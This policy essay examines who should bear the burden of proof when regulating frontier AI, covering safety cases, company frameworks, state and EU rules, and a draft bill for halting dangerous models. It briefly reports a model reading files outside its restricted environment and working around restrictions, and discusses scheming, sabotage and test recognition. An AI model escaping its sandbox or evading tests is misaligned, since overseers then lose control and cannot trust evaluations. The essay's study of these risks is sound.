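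Written plans have a similar weakness. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, people who wrote virology plans without a model scored an average of 0.27, while the highest average with Mythos Preview was 0.68. But plans written with its help still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an older model. A plan with four critical failures may be no more useful to an attacker than one with seven.

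Participants' own opinions are even weaker evidence. When biologists used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so nobody tested whether that was true. In the laboratory trial, people without a model became more convinced over time that one would have helped them, while people with a model became less convinced that it helped.

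A single demonstration can settle a narrow claim. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 read files beyond the restricted environment it was running in, which disproves the claim that it can't. That incident doesn't show how often this happens. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it checked. That figure is better evidence about ordinary use, but it includes only the cases the monitoring detected.

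## Rules that make AI developers show safety

When tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers argued that developers should carry it. They wrote that tests miss too much for anyone to presume a powerful model safe, and that governments may not acquire the expertise to find the dangers themselves. They wanted governments to set the acceptable level of risk and developers to show that they stay below it.

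This duty is lighter for weaker models, because a developer can easily show that a weak model won't help anyone build a weapon. People who expect AI to progress slowly therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

Akash Wasil and colleagues developed the idea in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). In their approach, the developer has to show that its model is safe and can't rely on a lack of evidence of harm. The evidence can cover how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how the developer trained it. The case also includes security and emergency plans, since a model that passes every test can still be dangerous if somebody steals it.

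### How to build a safety case

In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot through its own servers for a year. It claims that this will add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack with mass casualties. The argument divides the claim into parts that people can check separately:

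| Part of the argument | Developer's figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers who try to use the model | At most 10 | Threat estimates from police and intelligence agencies |
| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | At most 5% | Attempts by hired testers |
| Added chance that such an attacker succeeds | At most 0.2% | Laboratory trials and expert judgement |

The total is at most 10 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

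A reviewer can now say exactly where the argument fails. If a fifth of attackers would get past the safeguards, the risk is 4 in 1,000. The reviewer might also object that people who can beat the safeguards are probably better at biology. If the model raises their chance of success by 1 percentage point, the risk is 5 in 1,000. A thief who copied the model's weights would not face the safeguards, so the developer also needs a separate argument about security.

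The evidence also has to match the claim. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to misuse a model from 86 to 4.4 percent. This result doesn't show that a developer meets the 5 percent threshold in the table, which applies to attackers rather than attempts. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made 50 of them would get through at least once about 90 percent of the time. The developer would have to show that it bans such people well before their fiftieth attempt.

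Companies have published several arguments of this kind since 2025. That May, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the models they tested were too bad at stealth and at understanding their own situation to cause severe harm by scheming against their developers. An argument that models lack an ability is fairly simple to check, but it stops holding once models improve. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and rated the risk of this leading to catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but disputed some of its reasoning. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic needed a regulator's approval.

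The value of a safety case depends on the people who check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a recent safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company that has already announced a launch date may well be tempted to treat its own safety case the same way.

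### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

Large AI companies have published frameworks that promise stricter protections as their models become more capable. A company can add these protections once tests show a dangerous ability, or as soon as tests can't rule one out. The choice matters most after inconclusive results, like those of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. That trial could easily have missed a doubling of the novices' odds of success, so a company that had to rule out such an increase would add protections, while a company waiting for proof would do nothing.

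Anthropic used the more cautious trigger for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and called the model's new protections precautionary and provisional. The protections included filters to block help with weapons and more than 100 security measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's network. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without these protections.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires protections once a model reaches "High" capability, which for biology means giving meaningful help to a novice with basic training. But when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent that July, it applied those protections despite saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level.

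"Cannot rule out" still needs a probability threshold, because nobody can show that the chance of a hazard is zero. A company using the phrase might mean that the chance is above 1 percent or above 20 percent. This cautious trigger makes sense for Anthropic's filters because their drawbacks are fairly small. Sharma and colleagues report that the filters use about 24 percent more computing and raise refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cancelling a model on the same trigger would be much harder to justify.

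### Relaxing when a rival does

Each of the three companies has also reserved the right to do less if its competitors do less:

| Framework | When the company may relax | What it must do or show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the change, and find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk |
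| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No specific evidence |

These clauses rest on the argument that protecting a model adds little marginal safety if attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model that is at least as capable. The argument is sound within limits, but each company compares itself with a world its competitors have already made more dangerous. If five companies in turn each raise the risk by 10 percent and consider that small, the risk ends up 61 percent higher.

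OpenAI's clause requires the most evidence, though OpenAI judges that evidence itself. Relaxing safeguards should require at least a test showing that the rival's model gives attackers about as much help as the developer's own. It should also require a check that the rival's protections are weaker, since the rival may have safeguards it hasn't published.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to hold back on its own. *TIME* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy would therefore let it continue despite a significant risk if it considered itself to be in second place.

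### What the state laws and the EU code ask for

California's SB 53 makes these voluntary frameworks a legal duty. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish and follow a framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

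Under SB 53, developers still set their own standard of safety. A company that wrote a lax framework and followed it would comply. If it weakens its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic supported the law partly because competition might otherwise push developers to cut back their safety programmes. The law makes such cuts visible but does not prohibit them.

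| | What developers publish or report | What they must show about safety |
|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days | That they follow their own framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar documents, incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois | Similar documents | Much the same, with an independent audit |
| EU code of practice | Framework and model reports to regulators, incidents within 2 to 15 days | That the remaining risk is acceptable |

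The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to what the *Science* article proposed. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to release one of their most capable models only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. They must explain this judgement to the EU's AI Office and describe the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The developer still chooses the criteria, but regulators can challenge them. The code is voluntary, although companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

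### Presumptions in European liability law

Courts can also shift the burden of proof after an injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.

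The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A further presumption covers very complex products. For example, an AI health app might tell a user to take a dangerous dose. If the user would have excessive difficulty proving how the model went wrong, even with the company's files, the user only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

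This follows the access argument for burdens of proof. The company has the files, so it loses if it hides them. It still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for developers of frontier models, who often don't know why their models behave as they do.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those cases easier to prove. If the claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect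 of agreement.

### Anthropic's proposal for stopping a model

Liability comes too late for a disaster that a company could never pay for, so governments also want a way to stop a model beforehand. The US government improvised one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a reported vulnerability. LawAI explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that nobody had settled what evidence should trigger such a step. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for public criteria, including how to tell a bug the developer can patch from a national emergency.

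Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power of this kind with legal limits. As Lawfare quotes him, the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds "to present unacceptable risks". OpenAI had just published its own proposal, but its evaluator can't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

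On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would require much more proof. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

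Words like "foreseeable" and "imminent" describe what Commerce must prove, not how sure the judge must be. If the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" applied, Commerce would only have to show that an imminent risk of a disaster probably exists, not that the disaster will probably happen. But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the outside evaluators.

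Imminence may be the hardest part to prove. Suppose a model could teach people to make a virus, but making it would take them two years. The risk is foreseeable and serious, yet a judge could reasonably find that it isn't imminent. But if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, a court order could help only if it came before publication.

Hashim also reports that, under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, since the case is about a possible catastrophe, but a law that lists only the costs of blocking a model could lead a judge to give too little weight to the benefits.

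Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the proposal as a starting point. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, which was a reasonable concern after the Fable 5 shutdown. He added that the bar can't be so high "that the power never gets used when it's needed", and compared the plan to emergency orders for workplace dangers.

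Mowshowitz replied that under American workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz wants the same sequence for AI, with the halt coming before the argument.

A short halt can be justified by weaker evidence than a long one because it costs less. Suppose that halting a model costs its developer and users $10 million a day and would prevent a possible disaster. A five-day halt costs $50 million, so if the disaster would cost $1 billion, the halt breaks even when the probability of disaster is 5 percent. A 100-day halt costs $1 billion, so it breaks even only if the same disaster is certain. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the 100-day halt breaks even at a probability of 1 percent. A single standard of proof for every order will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

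As Cimino noted, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion come from California law, but in SB 53 they determine which risks a developer has to assess and report. A high threshold in SB 53 reduces paperwork, while in the draft it limits when the government can act. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds and promised to revise the wording on state laws.

The draft would require the government to persuade the court with evidence that mostly belongs to the developer. Commerce would rely heavily on outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But the developer could pay these evaluators, and they could certify themselves as qualified. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would be more balanced if failing to give evaluators full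 access counted against the developer in court, as refusing to disclose evidence does under the EU's liability directive.

### Whether a duty to show safety is a ban

Opponents of putting the burden of proof on developers argue that nobody can prove a model safe, so the duty would ban every model it covers. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes a milder objection, that requiring approval in advance would slow releases and raise barriers to new companies.

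The claim about a ban is right if "safe" means free of all risk, but regulators of dangerous industries grade risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to someone else's hazard. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Nuclear plants operate under this system, although nobody has proved them free of all risk.

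One federal draft bill takes a similar approach to AI. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, it would require enough protection against catastrophic risks that a model's expected benefits outweigh them. The essay warns that without a minimum standard, auditors' judgements of what is adequate could become box-ticking. Another concern is that the benefits go partly to the company and its customers, while everyone bears the risks.

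Grading doesn't fully answer the objection. A developer can estimate how often its filters fail, but has no comparable way to measure the chance that a model will escape human control, particularly if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a regulator required proof that this chance is below 1 in a million, no developer could honestly supply it today. The regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or admit that it was imposing a ban. It could also allow a limited release, for example to a few hundred monitored customers, while the developer gathers more evidence.

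Small developers have a different complaint, which is the cost. A $5 million safety case is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but unaffordable for a startup with $3 million. Most proposals exempt small companies for this reason. Anthropic's June framework, as Quartz (2026) describes it, would cover a developer only if it used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model and either had over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. An exempt company could still produce a dangerous model, perhaps by adapting a larger company's. A cheap test for the most dangerous abilities, which the government could pay for, would address that risk better than a full safety case.

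These rules are harder to meet for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters. In the chatbot example, every attacker would then get past the safeguards, so the risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. The developer would face the same standard of proof but could no longer cite its safeguards, which were one of its main arguments. To support the original claim, it would have to show that the model adds at most 0.01 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success.

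Even so, developers of open models can make a case that their models are safe. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. That version still fell short of OpenAI's "High" level and did not substantially exceed what other open models could already do. That same month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported that removing dangerous biology texts from the training data made small models resist up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material. The models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, so the method alone doesn't show that models that can search the web are safe.

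## Assigning the burden for each kind of claim about frontier AI

A duty to make a safety case puts one burden of proof on one party. But disputes about a frontier model usually involve several claims, such as whether a kind of harm could happen, whether this model could cause it, and whether a rule to prevent it would cost too much. The reasons for putting the burden on one side differ between these claims, so no single assignment will suit them all.

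The allocation in the table is this reference's own synthesis, though parts of it are older. In online debates about pausing AI development, for example, people have suggested that critics should first have to show that AI could be dangerous, and then each developer should have to show that its own product is safe.

| Claim | Who must persuade | Who must supply data | Standard of proof | Default | Review |
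|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A type of harm is plausible | Whoever wants a safeguard | The same people, plus developers' incident records | A route to the harm that outside experts find credible | No special duties | Every two years |
| A model has the dangerous capability | The developer, who must show that it doesn't | The developer, with checks by outside testers | Chance of the capability below the break-even probability | Protections apply | Each new model or major upgrade |
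| Its protections are adequate | The developer | The developer, with outsiders trying to beat them | Remaining risk below a limit the government sets | Limited release to monitored customers | Yearly, and after a serious incident |
| A rule costs too much | Whoever opposes the rule | Companies, from their own records | Costs probably exceed expected benefits | The government's published estimate stands | After a year in force |
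| A safeguard can go | Whoever wants to remove it | Agencies on results, companies on costs | The same kinds of evidence as for adoption | The safeguard stays | Within three years |

The review dates are rough judgements. The other entries depend on the stakes, who has the facts, how easily people can undo a mistake, and what compliance costs.

### Where the entries come from

The standard for showing that a type of harm is plausible should be fairly low, because meeting it only triggers a duty to test and report. The $3 million reporting duty in the earlier example was worth having if it had about a 1.6 percent chance of exposing a hazard the government would otherwise miss. Supporters of a safeguard should still have to make their case first, or developers would have to answer every scenario anyone could invent. Supporters should set out the steps by which the harm would happen, so that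 experts can identify any that fail.

The burden then moves to the developer because the developer controls access to the model. In the running example, passing the test that catches 60 percent of hazards lowers the chance of a hazard below the break-even probability, but passing the test that catches 20 percent doesn't. A developer therefore gains from using a better test under this rule, whereas it would gain from using a worse one if everyone presumed models safe until a test found a hazard.

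How much evidence to require that a model's protections work depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose that releasing a model brings $10 million of benefits, and that an attacker who beat its protections would do $1 billion of damage if nobody could withdraw it. The release breaks even at a 1 percent chance of failure. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and could stop the attack after a tenth of the damage, the release breaks even at 10 percent. A government can therefore reasonably ask for much better evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights, which it can't withdraw.

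The government should set the limit on remaining risk, as Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed in *Science*. President Trump's accord with AI companies doesn't do this. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

Companies have the best records of what a rule costs them, so they bear the burden of proving that cost when they oppose the rule. But whoever proposes the rule should publish an estimate first, so that a company that thinks the estimate is too low has to give evidence only for the difference.

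### Removing a safeguard

Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard should have to answer the same questions as the people who wanted to adopt it: how likely the hazard is, how much loss the safeguard prevents, and what it costs. They should use the same kinds of evidence and count the protection people would lose. A forecast can justify removing a safeguard that was adopted on the basis of a forecast, unless better records have since become available. The same rule applies to preemption.

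A rule adopted without a full impact assessment can be easier to remove. The EU's AI literacy duty never had such an assessment, so its critics did not owe one either, but they still had to say what people would lose without the duty.

A safeguard should be quick to remove if officials adopted it in an emergency, before they could collect evidence. One example is the June 2026 order on Fable 5, which was based on an evaluation that a Cato Institute analysis calls obscure and debatable. Officials may occasionally need to act this way, but such an order should end within weeks unless they provide the missing evidence.

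The other is a safeguard that has failed its own review. A law on incident reports could provide that the duty to report ends, without further study, if nobody can name a decision that the reports changed after three years. Someone outside the agency should do the review, because officials who disliked the duty could make it fail by not reading the reports.

### Expiry dates and triggers

A safeguard with only a review date stays in force unless someone persuades legislators to remove it. A sunset date, on which a law expires unless legislators renew it, shifts the burden to the safeguard's supporters, who have to persuade legislators first to pass it and later to keep it.

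Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026 applied the three-year limit to developers' reporting duties and the government's AI testing centre as well as to the displacement of state laws. The Cato Institute analysis raises the concern that this would build a complex system whose survival depends on the politics of a later Congress. That is a real drawback, but the draft at least treated both sides evenly, since companies would have lost their protection from state laws at the same time as the public lost the federal safeguards.

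The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argues that the tools of AI regulation should be at least as tentative as its goals. An essay in The Dispatch takes economists' argument about the value of waiting and applies it to regulators. Both arguments support sunsets on costly substantive rules, on preemption and on anything adopted in a hurry. They give less support for a sunset on a cheap reporting duty, which produces the information people would be waiting for. A deadlocked legislature could let such a duty lapse even if no one had shown it was useless, so a review date with a published evaluation suits it better.

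A trigger, or "if-then" rule, lets legislators argue about the standard before anyone knows which company it will affect. OpenAI applied its own trigger in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. A law could set the test and the response, so that a company could not change either when it became inconvenient. A trigger can also end a safeguard, for instance if two independent trials, each large enough to detect a doubling of an attacker's chances of success, find no such effect.

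Thresholds that trigger legal duties need regular review. Lawfare published a warning that many more models than intended would soon pass a computing threshold used in AI legislation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that grew out of the June draft, a Commerce Department official must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, the official would have to ask Congress for a new law. The bill therefore makes it easier to release developers from its duties than to extend those duties to more developers. An official who can raise a threshold should also be able to lower it on equally good evidence.

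### When a developer withholds its data

A regulator who asks for test results and gets nothing can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing results are unfavourable. Whether that is fair depends on why developers stay silent.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are hazardous. If 90 percent of the developers with harmless models share their results, but only 20 percent of those with hazardous models do, then 90 harmless and 80 hazardous models have no shared results. The chance that a model without shared results is hazardous is 80/170, or about 47 percent. If 60 percent of the developers with harmless models instead withhold their results, to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers, the chance falls to 80/620, or about 13 percent.

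An adverse inference is much fairer when the developer could have shown its results privately. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure way to submit sensitive information, and the June draft would have given auditors access to unredacted records. Once such a channel exists, a company's need to keep its results from the public no longer explains why the regulator hasn't seen them.

The inference also has to cover companies that never ran the test. Otherwise, a company's safest course would be not to test. An essay in Fortune (2026) suggests a complementary measure, legal protection for companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly. The inference should also apply to claims about costs. A company that says a rule is ruinous but won't show the regulator its accounts has not met its burden.

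### A testing duty, adopted and then ended

Legislators are considering a duty to test every new frontier model. They estimate that a new model has a 5 percent chance of being hazardous. In the running example, that is too low to justify adopting the $10 million safeguard for every model but too high to justify removing it. Supporters of the duty have persuaded outside experts that the harm is plausible. Companies report that testing costs $3 million per model. Sixty percent of hazardous models fail the test, as do 5 percent of harmless ones. The government would apply the safeguard to any model that fails, which would cost $12 million, including the cost of changing the rules.

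Two years later, a company asks legislators to end the duty. It has trained several models to have the dangerous ability. The test caught only 20 percent of them because the newer models recognised it. Outside testers got the same result.

| Average per model | At adoption | At removal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $6.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Cost of safeguards on models that fail | $0.9 million | $0.7 million |
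| Cost of testing | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Net benefit of the duty | $2.1 million | −$1.7 million |

Legislators were right to adopt the duty and would be right to end it in this form. If passing or repealing the law costs $2 million, adoption recovers that cost with one model and repeal with two. The company met its burden with the same kind of evidence its opponents had used, and it had to subtract the $2 million of protection per model that people would lose. If it had counted only the savings, it would have claimed a gain of $3.7 million per model instead of $1.7 million.

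Legislators should also ask whether a better test exists, much as the Supreme Court in *State Farm* expected the transport department to consider airbags before dropping the whole rule. If another test costs the same and still catches 60 percent of hazards, they should switch to it.

The company's case for ending the duty would have been weaker if it had shown only that the last ten models all passed. With a 60 percent test, the duty is still worth having unless the chance of a hazard in the next model is below about 3.2 percent. Ten passes might show that the chance is that low, but only if the next model resembles the last ten.

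### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Some evidence would help attackers if it became public. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

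On 2 December, America's National Security Agency and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings about cryptography in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He declined to name the algorithms.

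This is fairly good evidence that the weaknesses exist. Two competitors made the announcement together, and two governments supported it. Both companies also moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for show. However, the British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be. AI companies also benefit when people believe their models are powerful.

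The secrecy caused problems. On 3 December, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That may have been true of the public evidence, but the relevant evidence was secret. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes cryptographers guessing at the affected algorithms from hints in official guidance, and fears that organisations will now rush to replace their systems, at greater cost and with more failures.

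Outsiders also can't tell whether officials drew the right conclusion. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move immediately, while the British agency kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The two agencies may have different systems to protect, or may disagree about how serious the weaknesses are.

Anthropic had been more open when publication was safer. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, some falsely claiming that AI had broken the widely used RSA system. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that by 1 December cryptographers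 had judged the results no threat to existing cryptography.

When evidence is too dangerous to publish, the burden of proof should stay with the same party, but a panel with security clearance could examine the evidence instead of the public. The panel should include people who work for neither the developer nor the agency that wants to rely on the evidence. It would publish its conclusion, how confident it is, which decisions the evidence supports, and a date by which it will reconsider the secrecy. The same process should apply whether a company cites secret tests to show that its model is safe or a government cites them to restrict a model.

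If an attack on a code works in practice, a checker can confirm this without learning the method by giving the finder a newly encrypted message to open. A weakness that only makes a code somewhat easier to break is harder to demonstrate this way, and nobody can safely demonstrate a biological weapon, so those cases will depend more on the panel's judgement.

For attacks on cryptography, the December statement is strong evidence that the harm is plausible and that some models have the capability. It is much weaker evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Both companies said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop such attacks, but they gave no evidence of how well those safeguards work. Under the allocation here, they would still have to provide that evidence to a regulator.

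### A shared record of harm

Every row of the table depends on information that hardly anyone collects in a consistent form. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Omaar (2024) objected that legislators knew too little about how AI harms develop to design good rules, and that rewriting the bill would not fix this. Omaar was right about redrafting, but a law can require somebody to collect the missing facts. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes California's SB 53 as such a law and notes that the state must still decide how to sort the incident reports it receives.

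In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardised system to track AI harms, with independent checks. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised tests because developers are improving their models faster than anyone is improving ways to check them.

A count of harms is useful only alongside a measure of use. If incidents double in a year while use quadruples, the rate per use has halved. The same record should include compliance costs and delayed products.

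### Gaming, expertise and competition

Developers could game this scheme by choosing friendly auditors. The FRONTIER Act addresses this well. If a model turns out to lack acceptable protection, the organisation that verified it loses its licence unless it can show that it identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and was ignored. This gives auditors a strong reason to look for faults, though they may also report trivial ones to protect themselves. Advocates could game the scheme too, by producing one frightening scenario after another. Because the standard for plausibility is low, the damage will be limited only if the resulting duties stay cheap to comply with.

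Regulators may lack the expertise to judge what developers send them. An essay in Newsday warns that agencies can't police AI with "a dozen lawyers and programmers on the verge of retirement", and asks for money and talent before new duties or alongside them. Alongside is better, because if funding had to come first, opponents could block every duty by refusing to fund the agency. The June draft would have given the federal testing centre $100 million a year. If an agency still can't review a file by its deadline, the developer should be able to start a limited release, so that a staff shortage at the agency doesn't lead to an indefinite ban.

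Courts can help with this. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges can assess what care was reasonable in each case after a harm, so nobody has to update the rules in advance. But lawsuits can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements that set no precedent, so the paper treats lawsuits as a supplement to regulation.

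The Advocates' *Freedom First* argues that urgent rules nearly always benefit companies large enough to absorb the cost and help write them. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this advantage with two tiers of requirements. A developer has to publish a framework and pay for yearly audits only if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending face the fuller assessment by a licensed verifier. Few startups would reach even the lower tier. The concern that large companies help write the rules is harder to answer, but publishing the evidence each company submits would help.

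The *Fortune* essay warns that if regulation slows American developers significantly while other countries advance, leadership will move abroad and AI will be no safer. Under the allocation here, this is a claim about costs and benefits, so whoever makes it should estimate how much activity would move. If 30 percent of the harm that a safeguard prevents would happen anyway through foreign models, the loss prevented falls from $200 million to $140 million, and the probability needed to justify adoption rises from 6 to about 8.6 percent. Foreign competition therefore makes the safeguard harder to justify but does not by itself rule it out. The argument does not apply to some safeguards. New cryptography protects a bank whether an American or a foreign model finds the weakness in the old kind, so the possibility of foreign discoveries is a reason to install it sooner.

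### How other values change the table

A reader who gives more weight to liberty might let developers release a model without special protections until somebody shows that it is dangerous, and would probably also put a sunset on every safeguard. Someone who expects AI to speed up medical research would count the delay as a larger cost. If that doubled the cost of the safeguard in the running example to $20 million, the government should adopt it above 11 percent instead of 6, and remove it below 9 percent instead of 4.

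Someone who cares more about the people exposed to the risk, because they never agreed to it, might give their losses double weight, which would lower the thresholds to 3 and 2 percent. A reader who accepts the argument from ruin would go further. They would oppose any release that could lead to extinction unless its safety was nearly certain, and they would almost never agree to remove a safeguard against extinction.

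These readers disagree about standards and defaults, but they have little reason to disagree about who should supply the data. The developer has the test results, regardless of anyone's views on liberty or extinction risk. A reader who expects those results to be reassuring loses little by asking for them.
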